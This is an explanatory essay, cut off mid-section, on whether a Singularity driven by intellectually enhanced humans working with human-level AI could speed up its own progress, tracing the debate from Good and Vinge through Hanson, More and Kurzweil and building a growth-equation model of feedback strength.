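# Whether a Singularity could speed up its own progress once upgraded humans and post-Turing AI work together

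## What exactly is the claim?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which intelligence greater than human drives technological change faster than unaided people can follow. Writers use the word loosely. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings, including a point beyond which prediction fails, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and a rate of progress that reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find the last of these plausible.

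One version of the Singularity idea holds that technology advances slowly today because people do the thinking, deciding and organising at human speed. On this view, people with enhanced intelligence, working with machines at or above human level, would remove that limit, and each advance would bring the next one sooner. Critics reply that this assumes too much about how far human intelligence can rise, how well large groups coordinate, and how quickly businesses and public bodies can change.

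### A drug on its way to patients

To develop a new drug, for example, biologists choose a protein that seems to drive a disease, and chemists design molecules to block it. They spend much of their time reading, arguing and deciding what to try next. Then they have to wait for cells to grow and to see whether animals on a high dose fall ill.

Trials in patients mix the two kinds of delay more thoroughly. Somebody has to write the protocol, an ethics committee has to approve it, and hospitals have to agree to take part. These steps are human-paced, meaning they cannot finish faster than people can think, decide, learn or agree. But a trial that tests whether patients live longer over five years takes about five years to produce an answer, however capable its staff are. Investors must also decide whether to pay for the next round, and regulators must read the file. A factory needs equipment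 as well as permits. After approval, doctors still have to learn when to prescribe the drug, and insurers have to agree to cover it.

A new computer chip follows a similar path. Engineers debate the design at human speed, the wafers then take weeks or months to process, and customers rewrite their software when they find time.

Better thinking can shorten some delays that look purely physical. For example, a good enough simulation of the liver might spare researchers an animal study. The argument depends heavily on how often this can happen. If it is rare, faster minds will spend most of their time waiting for results from cells and patients.

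### Good's argument, and what the newer version adds

The statistician Irving John Good set out the reasoning behind the loop in 1965. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. The novelist Vernor Vinge quotes the passage, including this condition, in *Technological Singularity* (1993).

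In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes the step that repeats. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any person. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than itself or anything else people could have designed. That machine can do the same, and so on. Chalmers distinguishes three grades: AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argues that the first grade would lead to the third. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, and it holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention.

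Good's step leaves open how large each improvement is and how long it takes. If the first machine gains 10 points on some scale of intelligence, its successor 5 more, the next 2.5, and so on, every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. The argument for an explosion needs a further assumption about the size of the gains, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

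Good's loop also contains only machines. The version examined here adds intelligence amplification, Vinge's term for increasing a person's mental abilities, which might be done through biology, implants or close use of computers. "Upgraded humans" are people whose abilities such methods have raised well beyond today's human range. A search engine amplifies intelligence a little, but using one does not make someone an upgraded human.

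In the argument, upgraded humans work with "post-Turing AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across intellectual work. Readers could mistake the term for a description of existing AI, because machines have already passed the Turing test.

### Passing a Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A human interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. If interrogators cannot reliably tell them apart, the machine passes.

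In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this game with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes and then decided which one was human. Some of the language models received only minimal instructions to seem human. Others were also told to act like a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. They later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

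| Machine witness | Chosen as the human, 5-minute games | Chosen as the human, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal instructions | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% | not tested |

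A score of 50% means that interrogators did no better than guessing. GPT-4.5 with its persona scored above 50%, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human. The Llama result is weaker, since undergraduates picked that model as the human in only 45% of their games.

A Finnish experiment provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle in Finnish, which has relatively little training text and a wide gap between its written and colloquial forms. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Seventeen judges identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly, and 3 were too unsure to count either way. The researchers counted this as a pass because accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. That standard is lenient with 36 games because,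 by rough arithmetic from their figures, judges who were right two times in three could have produced the same result.

*Human or Machine?* (2026) describes a spoken test in which no system persuaded listeners that it was human more than 38% of the time in English, while human speakers managed 87%. The systems tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are older than today's leading models, so the gap may since have narrowed. Still, the result shows that success in typed chat need not carry over even to a telephone call, which is a routine part of many jobs.

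The table above gives the stronger reason for caution. GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA, even though only GPT-4o can draft a contract or find a bug in a program. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Ignorance was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Bergen, a cognitive scientist, concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

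Post-Turing AI has to match people at every kind of work, and passing or failing the Turing test is therefore weak evidence of whether a machine qualifies. The models that passed did so without matching people at every kind of work. They had to sound like a person for fifteen minutes, but they didn't have to plan a two-year trial or notice in month nine that it was going wrong. A machine that could run a whole drug programme might fail the test because it knew too much to be mistaken for a person.

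### Five premises

With the terms in place, the argument comes to this:

1. Human-paced steps are the main limit on technological progress now.
2. Human intelligence can rise substantially, and soon.
3. Upgraded humans and post-Turing AI work well together, and achieve more than either would alone.
4. The gains in ability outrun the growing difficulty of making further gains.
5. Businesses and institutions speed up too.

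These premises are not equally important. If raising human intelligence proves slow, or if people merely get in the way of capable machines, the partnership fails, but a loop involving only machines could still work. In this loop, called recursive self-improvement, AI contributes to the research that produces more capable AI. It would still depend on compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI.

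Both loops could slow down as problems get harder. Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so a team twice as able may face problems more than twice as hard. Economists use the term "returns to research" for how much capability improves when research effort rises, after allowing for this growing difficulty. If returns are poor, upgraded humans and post-Turing AI would need more and more effort to keep progress at its old pace.

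The premises about human-paced steps and institutions concern what remains slow once thinking is fast. If regulators, hospitals and boards of directors keep their present habits, discoveries will arrive faster than these institutions can act on them. How much this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as machine work, can replace another, such as human work. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however plentiful the other becomes. This problem matters for the broader claim about technological progress, which is about drugs reaching patients and chips reaching customers. It matters much less for Chalmers's conclusion, which a superintelligence in a single laboratory would satisfy even if no new drug reached a pharmacy.

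### A jump, faster growth, or accelerating growth

People who accept all five premises may still disagree about what follows, because "faster progress" can mean three different things. Suppose technological capability, on some agreed measure, now grows by 2% a year, doubling every 35 years.

Upgraded researchers and their machines might cause a one-time jump in the level of technology by clearing a backlog of problems that were already within reach. Capability would double in a few years, and then growth would settle back to 2% a year. The gain would be permanent, but the next doubling would take 35 years, as before.

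Alternatively, growth might rise to 7% a year and stay there. Capability would then double about every ten years, which would transform a society within one lifetime, but each doubling would take as long as the one before. Sandberg's survey includes a simple model of this, in which an economy reinvests all its output and grows at a constant percentage rate.

In the remaining case, the growth rate keeps rising. For example, the first doubling might take ten years, the next five, and the one after that two and a half. This is the only case in which progress speeds itself up. Sandberg describes a model of this kind by the economist Michael Kremer, in which more people produce more technology and more technology supports more people. In the model, both become infinite at a definite date.

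Chalmers quotes a version of the claim for computers that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that designers need two years of their own working time to double computing speed, and that they are programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, since a machine could think faster without thinking better. He also accepts that physics would stop the series somewhere, but the claim requires only that doubling times keep shrinking for a long stretch.

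Growth accelerates even if doubling times shrink slowly. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (ten years, then nine, then about eight), the first ten doublings take 65 years, and the eleventh still takes about three and a half. The feedback strength, γ, is positive when doubling times shrink and negative when they lengthen. Its size helps distinguish a hard takeoff, a transition to superhuman intelligence within days to months, from a soft one that lasts years to decades.

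The drug example helps show which outcome the premises support. If upgraded staff and capable AI cut the office work on every new medicine from years to weeks, drugs will arrive more often. If promising targets remain as easy to find as before, growth will be faster but steady. If the easy targets run out, the rate will fall back and the lasting gain will be a one-time jump. For the rate to keep rising, the products of one round of research must speed up the next round by more than the harder problems slow it down. A new heart drug does little to speed up the search for the next one, but a better chip helps more with chip research because chip designers work on computers.

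A sudden change would not show which of these was happening. Sandberg describes a case in which machine ability rises at a constant rate from a very low level while human ability stays the same. Observers notice little for years because they are bad at telling weak machines apart. Then the machines cross the narrow range of human ability and seem to leap ahead, although their progress has not accelerated.

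## How did the argument arise, and what did its first critics say?

Most of the dispute over whether progress would keep speeding up starts from an essay that Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arrive in four ways. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or large networks might do so together with the people using them. The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. People are part of every route except the first, and Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" mainly for the work on networks and interfaces.

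### Why amplification looked like the easier road

Vinge thought amplification was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. The human brain already solves the hardest problems in building a mind, so engineers who start from a person have less to invent. He wrote that even in 1993, someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

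The research he proposed was mostly modest. He suggested that teams of people and programs enter chess tournaments, and that decision-support software take guidance from its users as well as give it. Working groups might need new rules of order, with shared databases and a way to separate members' expertise from their egos. A link into the brain carrying only 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who otherwise have to communicate through menus. A connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes with great precision.

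Of these ideas, the one about groups best fits the delays in a drug trial, which often happen because twenty people have to agree, however quickly each of them thinks.

Vinge also expected that if the Singularity never came, designers would fail to automate their own work, and hardware improvements would level off because unaided people could push them no further. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Both remarks anticipate the claim that human-paced steps limit progress, since people would slow the use of technology as well as its invention.

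### The argument from faster simulation

Vinge based his case for acceleration on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests every variation in the real world, often over many generations. People can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A species might need a very long time to evolve a thicker coat, but a cold person can imagine wearing the skin of an animal that has one. Machines that ran such tests faster than a brain can would bring another jump in speed. They could also design better machines, so Vinge saw no reason why the next jump should not come even sooner.

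The history supports part of this. A new way of testing ideas raised the pace of progress enormously once, and it could do so again. But a single case is little evidence of how large the next gain would be or whether gains would keep arriving at shorter intervals. People also got their thousandfold advantage only on problems they could picture correctly. A faster simulator helps to the extent that somebody knows enough to program it, and for much of human biology nobody does.

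### More's surge

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, because he felt that conversations about it wandered too much to test it. Thirteen did, but Good, who was also invited, did not. Vinge replied to each commentator. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that two weeks of open debate then followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in using technology to go beyond human limits.

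The philosopher Max More agreed with Vinge about where AI was heading. He had no doubt that it would reach human level at some point, and he hoped to become a superintelligence himself. But he disputed that superintelligence would follow almost automatically from human-level AI, and that the world would then change completely within weeks.

Vinge had suggested in his essay that a dog's mind might never reach a human insight, however fast it ran. More applied the same thought to people, arguing that a human mind running at very high speed would still have a limited imagination and lose its way in long chains of reasoning. It would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. Human society already gets some of the benefit of a fast mind by dividing research among many people, yet cognitive scientists haven't produced anyone smarter than a human. More saw no reason why machines of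 the same ability should do better just by thinking faster.

He then argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of other people, companies and machines to change anything outside the laboratory. It would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations, though it would speed them up a little as they came to depend on it. As a precedent, More pointed to office computers. Businesses used them for decades before productivity clearly improved, because the gains came only when firms reorganised their work around the machines. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", meaning progress faster than any before it but without a sudden break.

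More's argument about slow partners is most persuasive when there are few superintelligences. He acknowledged that a handful of very fast minds would make little difference, while millions of them working together on science and on the structure of organisations would bring impressively swift improvements. He thought the most likely route was a closer integration of people and machines, which he expected to spread quickly and to make change more rapid than a lone superintelligence could. This is close to the partnership version of the argument. If millions of managers, investors and officials are upgraded, a superintelligence has fewer slow partners to wait for, although its experiments take as long as before.

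### Hanson on easy gains and one-time jumps

Hanson's own contribution concerned growth rates. He imagined an engineer who makes herself 1% smarter and then repeats the exercise. If the task stays equally hard, she finishes each round about 1% faster than the last. If the first round takes a year, infinitely many rounds would take 101 years, and her intelligence would go to infinity within that time. But if each round is also 1% harder than the one before, the two effects cancel, so every round takes a year and she improves at a steady 1% a year forever. If each round is 2% harder, she slows down.

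Hanson thought tasks usually get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so extra years of schooling eventually add less. Factory workers get quicker with practice, but their improvement slows. Average IQ scores rose throughout the twentieth century, but no faster towards its end. Computers made engineers far more capable, yet the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, known as Moore's law, did not speed up.

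The comparisons with schools and factories are weaker because pupils and workers learn things that others already know how to do, while research has no such fixed end. The chip industry is much closer to the proposed loop because its products help to design their successors. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, pointed out on the mailing list (1998) that engineers were already using each chip to design a faster one, and he doubted that they could have built current chips without the earlier ones. This feedback was strong, but it seems to have been just about strong enough to offset the growing difficulty, which produces steady exponential growth and a feedback strength near zero.

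Hanson's other point was that a one-time gain in speed raises output only once. Suppose calculation accounts for a tenth of the cost of everything an economy produces, and a new machine halves that cost. The economy can then produce about 5% more with the same resources, but the following year it goes back to growing at its old rate. Vinge was describing a long series of such gains, which Hanson's point doesn't rule out.

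Hanson still accepted that copies of human minds running on computers might bring spurts of growth, partly because the number of workers would no longer depend on how fast people have children. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he argued that growth can in principle become very fast once technology creates enough demand for investment, and that whether it keeps accelerating depends on the shape of that demand. He was bolder by 2008, when the economics site Econlib quoted him as saying that if a new transition followed the pattern of the last two, the coming of agriculture and of industry, growth would speed up between 60 and 250 times. He said the world economy would then double in between a week and a month, down from about 15 years, although dividing 15 years by those factors gives between three weeks and three months. In his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*,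 he named machine intelligence at human level or above as the kind of tool that could start such a transition.

### What Vinge answered

Several of the critics had said that the world would slow down any superintelligence. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford compared this effect to friction. He said that however fast progress became, something would always break down or run short of power, and the few who got far ahead would still have to deal with everyone else to get physical things done. Vinge replied that superhuman entities would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind. If he was right, most of More's argument about slow partners would also fail. But the entities would first have to build this infrastructure, on land that somebody owns and with equipment from ordinary suppliers. Vinge did not say how they would do this or how long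 it would take.

Vinge also addressed adoption. In the past, rich regions were often slow to change because they had invested heavily in older equipment. Vinge expected an age of "throw-away" infrastructure, in which new technology would be so much better and so easy to install that even owners with huge investments would have to switch. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (Vinge and Kurzweil, 2002), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that even poor farmers in China and Mexico would soon be using mobile phones. Phones fit Vinge's argument well because a farmer can start using one the same day. A hospital changing its records system is a harder case, because it has to retrain hundreds of staff and move every patient's records while staying open.

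Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never arrive, and he suggested a rule that might explain why. Under "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law," as he called it, the maximum possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubles every two years, that maximum rises by the same fixed amount every two years, which is a shrinking share of the total. Large projects would keep failing because of their complexity. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of software's effectiveness.

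He also said he would bet on the Singularity if the most powerful systems came from less predictable methods borrowed from biology, and on the Counterpoint if programmers went on specifying every step of a system's behaviour. He thought that in ten or fifteen years people might describe the biology-inspired systems in animal terms. By this test, the evidence now favours the Singularity, though it came later than he expected. Developers train today's neural networks on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule.

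Two more of his signs concerned people's place in the economy. One was that the best research organisations would no longer be short of scientists, engineers and businesspeople. The other was lasting technological unemployment, in which jobs disappear rather than just moving to other industries. The first is more useful for the argument about human-paced steps, because a laboratory that cannot finish a project for lack of skilled people is still progressing at a human pace.

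By then he ranked amplification lower than he once had. In a message to the mailing list, he agreed that it might develop slowly, but said that it might be explosive once it happened and could emerge from research that had seemed unimportant to the public. He listed the possible futures in order, though he called it foolish to bet on them. He put a very sudden takeoff from finely distributed computer systems first and no Singularity at all second. Amplification tied for third with a gentler scenario in which humanity and its machines gradually form a single larger organism.

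Vinge's claim about amplification is hard to test, because decades of slow progress are consistent both with it and with the view that amplification will never have much effect. In the 2002 chat he described the routes to the Singularity as intertwined. People with better natural memories, for instance, would find the first close links with computers much easier to use. Several improvements that do little separately might then have a larger effect together. That makes a late burst of progress possible, but gives no reason to expect one in any particular decade.

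### The quarrel over timing

Vinge prefaced his replies by warning that he had often answered with conjectures and scenarios, some supporting a critic and some opposing, which were not consistent with one another. He wished to defend only two claims, neither of which was about how fast the change would be. The first was that superhuman intelligence was plausible after a few more years of progress, and the second was that it would produce kinds of progress harder to understand than those of the past.

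Hanson thought this left out the part that mattered. Vinge's radical suggestion, he wrote on the mailing list, was that superhuman machines would appear and remake the world within a few decades, with most of the change taking only a few years. Hanson thought almost anyone could accept that this might happen over the next billion years. Vinge had acknowledged that the transition might be slower, but Hanson thought he still needed an analysis to support the fast version.

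Hanson looked for such an analysis in the argument from simulation, which he took to mean that progress speeds up when the processors involved speed up. He thought history contradicted this. Economic growth had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and growth hardly changed in the twentieth century even though computers became vastly faster.

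The programmer Hal Finney suggested there might be a threshold. Computers had so far added very little to humanity's total thinking power, but on existing trends they would exceed it within a few decades. He also suggested that economic growth might be the wrong measure, because laboratories could produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would then push ahead while others held back, and he called the resulting strain "social shear".

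Hanson replied that this was nothing new. There had always been more ideas than people could put to use, and how fast they could absorb change had long limited growth. He reckoned that even if computing came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its present rate, the economy would double about every two years, and he was unsure that this was fast enough for Vinge. Such growth would still be extraordinary, but it would be steady rather than accelerating.

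If there is a threshold, as Finney suggested, Hanson's evidence from the twentieth century might not settle the matter. But the idea is then hard to test, because if growth stays flat, one can always say that the threshold is a little higher. To be useful, the idea needs an estimate of how much machine thinking is enough. Finney roughly compared total computing power with total brainpower, but he assumed that computers would have problem-solving methods as good as people's.

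Hanson next considered Yudkowsky's example of designers who run on the computers they improve, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. The example implies that the rate of improvement should rise in proportion to the thinking devoted to it. But Hanson noted that the human population had tripled since 1930, and hardware was not doubling three times as often. He also did not expect twice as many chip researchers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that the example was only an introduction to positive feedback, not a forecast. It left out improvements in the quality of thought, which he considered more important than speed. He also thought that any technology able to raise intelligence would make later progress depend on how far progress had already gone.

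By the middle of September Hanson had given up. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote. He had hoped that Vinge had a specific theory people could examine, but found someone with dramatic opinions about the speed of change who was unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them. The complaint is somewhat harsh, since Vinge had given a reason, the analogy with natural selection, and had openly said how uncertain he was. But the analogy didn't provide a rate, and there was no way to tell from the exchange whether the second doubling should take half as long as the first or nine-tenths as long.

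### Would business speed up as well?

In February 2002, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) extended the argument to how companies work. Both men expected the Singularity around the middle of the century, but they disagreed about what would happen before then.

Kurzweil held that technology accelerates because each generation of tools helps people make the next. In his simple model, computing power grows in proportion to knowledge about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. This gives ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil got a rising growth rate by adding the assumption that spending on computing also grows exponentially. He and the roboticist Hans Moravec then considered what would happen if spending increased along with knowledge. Total computing power would grow as the square of knowledge, each doubling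 of knowledge would take about half as long as the last, and the model would reach infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil remarked on how small a change in the assumptions separates the two outcomes.

More found the trends impressive but said that they described the invention of technology better than its use. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone had all taken decades to have their full effect. As a business adviser, he had watched many customer-management software projects fail. The software worked, but the firms had planned badly and had not changed their procedures or staff incentives. He argued that technologies and people would advance at different rates and that the slower would hold back the faster. He guessed that this might delay the transition by a couple of years to twenty.

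Kurzweil accepted that rates of change differ but denied that the slow parts hold back the fast ones. He said that some people still plough with oxen, but that this had not appreciably slowed Intel's progress with microprocessors. He compared cultural resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. He also said that people were adopting new technologies faster than before, and that organisations that could not master change would not thrive.

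The example of the oxen shows where the two men were addressing different points. A farmer with a plough can't delay chip designers, because they don't need anything from him. But they do need factories, money and customers, and a delay in any of those can hold up the next chip. Competition also removes such delays less easily than Kurzweil suggested. A better firm needs time to grow before it can replace a slow one, and a slow drug regulator has no competitor to replace it.

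Kurzweil's figures also give More some support. He estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. At those rates, price-performance improves 64-fold in the time it takes developers' productivity to double. A project that needs a lot of new software will depend much more on developers' productivity than on processors.

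Neither man quite said that companies would run faster because enhanced people and human-level machines would be conducting their business. More came closest. He expected people to eventually understand thought, emotion and social processes well enough to adjust them, so that these would no longer seriously slow progress. But he thought such advances would probably arrive only shortly before the Singularity, so these limits would remain for most of the time before it. Forecasts like Kurzweil's might therefore overestimate early progress and underestimate progress in the final stretch, when practice caught up with technology.

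In the partnership argument, upgraded people would speed up slow institutions, but the research needed to produce those people has to pass through the same institutions while they are still slow. A firm developing a memory implant would depend on investors, surgeons, volunteers and a regulator, all working at today's pace. Machines could bring some of the speed-up forward if they can take over enough of the work before anyone is upgraded.

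More returned to the subject of brakes in 2025 with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, an essay in *Extropic Thoughts*. Kurzweil's emphasis shifted towards the machines. In the 2002 chat he had expected people to keep up with their technology by merging with it, beginning with tiny robots in the blood vessels of the brain. In his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quoted in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, he expects "stunning rates of progress" from taking people out of the loop of AI development, because computers work so much faster. On that view, an upgraded researcher would speed up AI development only if the upgrade made her nearly as fast as the machines she works with.

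## When does a feedback loop speed itself up?

Hanson left the 1998 debate without an answer to his main question, which was how much sooner each round of improvement should arrive than the one before. Growth economists have an equation that answers it, if its inputs can be measured. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the version that AI researchers now use to the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research.

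### The growth equation

Let A stand for technological capability and S for the research effort that goes into raising it. Leaving aside a constant that sets the units, capability grows at the proportional rate

A^(−β) × S^λ

"Proportional" means that the rate is a share of existing capability, as in 2% a year. β measures how fast problems get harder. If β is 0.6, each doubling of capability reduces the growth rate from the same research effort to 2^(−0.6), or about 66%, of its earlier value. λ measures how strongly the growth rate responds to added effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. Modellers usually put λ at 1 or below, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's results and have to coordinate.

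Research effort combines human work, H, and machine work, M:

S = H^(1−s) × M^s

The weight s, between 0 and 1, shows how much machine work counts toward total effort. At s = 0.5, doubling machine work while human work stays the same raises total effort by 41%. This formula assumes that people and machines can replace each other fairly easily, which is often untrue.

The feedback arises because human work (H) and machine work (M) both depend on capability (A). Machine work rises in proportion to capability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this link for AI software, where better systems add to the effective research workforce. Human work rises as A^h. If h is 0, better technology doesn't upgrade people at all. If h is 0.4, each doubling of capability lets people do 32% more research, because it also improves intelligence amplification.

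Putting these into the formula for S shows that research effort rises as A^(s + h(1−s)). The growth rate therefore rises as A^γ, where

γ = λ[s + h(1−s)] − β

This is the feedback strength, γ. The first part measures how much each gain in capability helps later research, and β measures the added difficulty. Each doubling of capability multiplies the growth rate by 2^γ, so each doubling takes 2^(−γ) times as long as the one before. Hanson's engineer, whose task gets 1% harder each time she gets 1% smarter, has a γ of zero.

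### A worked example

The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that λ is 1, β is 0.6, and the first doubling of capability takes ten years.

| Case | s | h | γ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People stay as they are | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 7% longer | 20 years |
| People improve along with technology | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 7% shorter | 5 years |
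| Machines take over most of the work | 0.9 | 0 | +0.3 | 19% shorter | 15 months |

The machines are equally good and the problems equally hard in the first two cases, but upgrading people is enough to turn a slowing process into an accelerating one. In the last case, replacing human work also makes the process accelerate without upgrading anybody, and with these numbers it has a larger effect.

Each approach also reduces the value of the other. When s is 0.5, raising h from 0 to 0.4 adds 0.2 to γ. When s is 0.9, the same improvement in people adds only 0.04, and when machines do all the research, it adds nothing. The partnership between upgraded humans and AI therefore matters most while people still do much of it.

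The equation also shows that even a large one-time upgrade is not enough to keep growth speeding up. If a one-time treatment doubled everybody's research ability in the first case above, growth would jump by 41%, but γ would still be −0.1, so growth would keep falling by 7% with each doubling of capability. After five doublings, it would be back at its rate before the treatment. To keep γ above zero, people's output has to rise by at least 15% with every doubling of capability.

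### Why real growth stops short of infinity

If γ stays above zero, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. In the second case, infinitely many doublings take about 150 years, and in the third about 53. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Modellers use the formula because it may fit a long period of growth before other factors change the pattern.

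A ceiling on capability could stop the loop from speeding up, because growth levels off as capability approaches it. Even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and so may the best possible neural network. Training data might also contain too little about some subjects for a machine to learn them well.

Ord pays more attention to the limit set by "generation time", which is how long it takes to go once around the loop, from one system to the better system it helps to build. In the growth equation, every small gain starts helping with research immediately, but in reality a gain helps only after somebody has built and tested the next system. If each round takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve rounds in a year, each adding a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any particular date.

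Capability can stay finite at every date even if each round is shorter than the last. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, and capability is still finite then, however large the gains. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's example, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Capability would then reach infinity even if each round added only the same fixed amount.

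Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round takes can shrink towards zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main training process for an AI model takes months. An AI system can revise the software around it in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same.

Growth could still accelerate. If an AI company's capability measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its doubling time would be shrinking, but Ord shows that growth continuing in this pattern would never reach infinity. He finds it plausible that rounds of AI research will get shorter until they reach some minimum, and that growth will speed up during this period. Growth would then continue at a fast but steady rate before levelling off.

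The minimum time also differs greatly between humans and AI. A new version of an AI model might take months, while a drug that improves memory might need years of trials before healthy people could take it. Even if upgrading people raised γ as much as improving machines did, the gains would feed back into research much later.

### How fast do problems get harder?

Researchers seldom measure β and λ separately, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β. If capability grows at a steady rate while problems get harder, research effort must be rising just fast enough to compensate. Then λ/β equals the growth rate of capability divided by the growth rate of effort. This ratio measures the returns to research, or how many times capability doubles each time effort doubles.

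The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It found that research productivity in computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, according to Riley Harris's summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The industry kept to Moore's law only by putting far more labour and money into research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), cites the same work as evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research effort to keep growing steadily.

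The feedback in chip design was therefore weaker than the regular doubling of transistor counts made it seem. If research effort rose eighteen-fold over the same period, that added effort from outside the loop compensated for the weak feedback.

The same figures also give the argument some support. At one doubling every two years, transistor numbers doubled about 21 times in that period, while effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded roughly five doublings of transistor numbers. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2. Chip research would then accelerate without more people or money if the weight of machine work were above 0.2 and machine work rose in step with transistor numbers.

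The second condition is doubtful, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't necessarily do twice as much useful research. Harris cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and predicting protein shapes. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

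Part of the difficulty is the choice of scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a player's underlying strength, which determines the odds of winning. The same progress is therefore linear in ratings and exponential in odds. To fit the growth equation, A has to measure how much research work the machines can do.

Estimates for AI software come closer to this. If new methods halve the computing power a model needs for a task, a laboratory can run twice as many copies on the same machines. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides the growth rate of this efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The main evidence on efficiency is the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the computing power needed fell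 about 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli combines this with three other estimates to get efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the ratio of the logarithms is 1.07.

Tadepalli compares this with estimates by Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025). The last column below converts each estimate into a change in doubling time. The conversion assumes that machines do all the research and that λ is 1, because the ratio alone determines whether γ is positive but not its size.

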